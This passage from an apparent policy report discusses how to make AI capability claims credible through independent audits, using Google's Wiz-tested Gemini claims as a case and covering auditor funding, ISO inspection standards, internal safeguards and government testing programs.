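A developer that chooses its own auditor could pick the most lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They would pattern it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

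Under a cooling-off period, someone who has just left Google should wait before auditing it, and an auditor should wait before joining Google. Few people have the right skills, and a long wait could exclude many of them, so the proposal lets recent former employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. For example, a former Google engineer could explain how Gemini's harness works but should not decide whether Wiz's comparison was fair.

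### Who chooses and pays

Developers' fees and philanthropists' grants pay for most AI evaluations today. Developers are about to hire more auditors themselves. On September 29, 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check each company's safety controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord is two pages long and creates no legal requirements.

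The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one.

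The main objection to letting developers choose and pay their auditors is that an auditor who wants to be rehired may be lenient. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and the Gujarat pollution trial showed how badly this arrangement can work. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that no other system is ready, and that fixed fees, standard terms and outside inspection of the auditors would limit the damage. These are fair reasons to start this way. Brundage and colleagues want progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to this one.

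A pooled fund would cut the direct tie between developer and auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that chooses and pays the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, so even the lowest payment would cover about ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. They would also rotate auditors after a set period so that none gets too close to one developer.

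Competitors who pool money and information for audits may break antitrust law. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from both civil society and industry. The fund's safety audits could still become lenient if all its contributors wanted that. This danger is smaller for audits of claims that one model beats another, because OpenAI and Anthropic would want the auditor to catch any exaggeration by Google.

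Insurers could choose the auditor instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate report. However, insurers care about the losses they cover, and a misleading benchmark score may never lead to a claim. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks can be global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurers could start with ordinary losses. A company that insures Gemini's customers against cyberattacks, for example, would want to know how many flaws the model misses.

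A government body could appoint auditors and pay them from taxes or a levy on developers. Politicians might then interfere or keep the findings secret, and the government may lack technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight body with several sources of funding and a board whose members several governments could appoint and remove. Private firms could do the technical work under that body.

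For a claim like Google's, the pooled fund is probably the best of the four options, since the rivals in the comparison would contribute to it. But it would take time to set up, while Google could commission a developer-paid audit next month.

### How inspectors and laboratories handle ownership

Older industries usually allow a tester owned by the manufacturer to do the work, but they label it differently from an independent tester and require safeguards.

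ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, which examine things such as elevators and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition had three types:

- **Type A** bodies are independent of the companies involved. They take no part in designing, making, supplying, owning or using the items they inspect, and European Accreditation applies the same test to government inspectors.
- **Type B** bodies belong to an organization involved with the items and inspect only for that organization. An example is a factory department that checks the factory's own boilers.
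- **Type C** bodies also belong to such an organization but may inspect for outside customers too. The same person may not both make and inspect an item.

Wiz would not qualify as Type A for tests of Gemini. The 2012 edition allowed common ownership only where the owner could not influence the result, and Google can influence Wiz's results. Type C would fit best, because Wiz also sells security testing to other companies.

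ISO (2026) has now replaced that edition. Its final draft, ISO (2025), kept Type A and merged the other two into "Type non-A". This label would suit Wiz because customers would see from it that the inspector isn't independent, without any suggestion that its work is bad or that it has done anything wrong.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, has no such types. A car maker's own crash laboratory can be accredited under it. The laboratory must look for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, and show how it removes or reduces them. It must also report a measurement's uncertainty where this affects how people can use the result. Google did not do this for Wiz's recall figures.

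A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule resembles a laboratory test, while an expert's opinion of how well a model attacked a website is closer to an inspection. Wiz could follow both standards without seeking accreditation. It could start by analyzing the risks to its impartiality in writing, and ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) has a possible format.

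### Separation inside the company

Google could make Wiz's results more credible without selling Wiz. The testers' managers could report to independent directors on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rather than to anyone responsible for selling Gemini. Those directors would set the testers' pay and approve any dismissals. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee to oversee safety controls, and the signatories aim to hold its first review by January 31, 2027. Google could have the same committee oversee the testers.

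Wiz could preregister its tests by leaving a dated copy of the plan with an outsider before it receives a new model. It could still change the plan if a website broke or a rival withdrew access, but it would have to record the reason. Wiz could also hide a unique string of characters in its task files. If a later Gemini model could reproduce the string, Google had probably trained it on the files, perhaps by accident.

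The testers would also need a written right to publish bad results. The rules suggested for the Carbon replication (14 days to point out errors and no veto) would work here too, with a longer delay if a result revealed a flaw that attackers could use before somebody fixed it.

These rules would help most with the everyday pressures that produce one-sided announcements, and less in a serious dispute, because Google could rewrite the rules or close the team. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, even when those auditors have some freedom from the product teams. An outside auditor could check whether Wiz had ever used its right to publish a bad result, and what happened to the people who published it.

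### What governments offer

The UK AI Security Institute is the most useful government tester for the public. It had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and it publishes more about its methods and findings than most, as in its December report on OpenAI's models. But it works with developers by agreement, so it could not demand Wiz's run logs.

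The United States has a testing program, but the public can see little of it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, asked agencies to let developers voluntarily share a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House had finished the program's framework by early August. The framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wiz tests these abilities too.

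The framework is confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

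The US government's main testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish assessments of models, but officials told it to stop in June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit kept testing models internally. In May, the Commerce Department had removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Officials may therefore know how Gemini compares with its rivals, but they do not share that information with buyers.

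A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require reviews and have the National Security Agency conduct them. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He may be right about the most dangerous capabilities, but an intelligence agency would probably publish little that a buyer could use.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can use these powers to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Like the code of practice, they would probably apply to Wiz's tests only if Google relied on those tests in a risk assessment.

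### Secrecy, staff and speed

Google and Wiz have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Test tasks can contain unfixed flaws, and a leak of Gemini's weights would seriously harm Google. Merging companies handle a similar problem by giving a small outside team access to confidential files under strict rules. An auditor could work in Google's offices, on Google's computers, and take nothing away. Google's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair. The summary should list any records Google refused to show, because secrecy could otherwise hide the most important problem.

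Qualified auditors are hard to find. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees. In November, Irwin warned in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) that too few people have the skills for a strict audit system like the one proposed in Massachusetts. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer may therefore still have trouble winning everyone's trust.

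The shortage of specialists in frontier AI matters less for an audit of Wiz than for an audit of everything Google does, because only part of the work needs them. Penetration testing and conventional security auditing are mature professions with many firms. An experienced tester could judge whether Wiz's websites were realistic, a statistician could check the margin of error, and an ordinary auditor could trace who approved the announcement.

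New models arrive faster than auditors can finish. Google cited Wiz's tests of four Gemini models between July and October 2026, and an AAL-2 audit of the first could easily have lasted until the fourth was on sale. Krywko warned in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that test methods also become outdated quickly.

Brundage and colleagues suggest basing how often something is checked on how fast it changes. An auditor could examine Wiz's reporting lines, pay and publication rights once a year, because these change slowly. For each new model, the same auditor could spend a few days comparing Wiz's test plan and run logs with the announcement. Google could release the model on schedule but withhold the claim about Wiz's testing until the auditor had finished.
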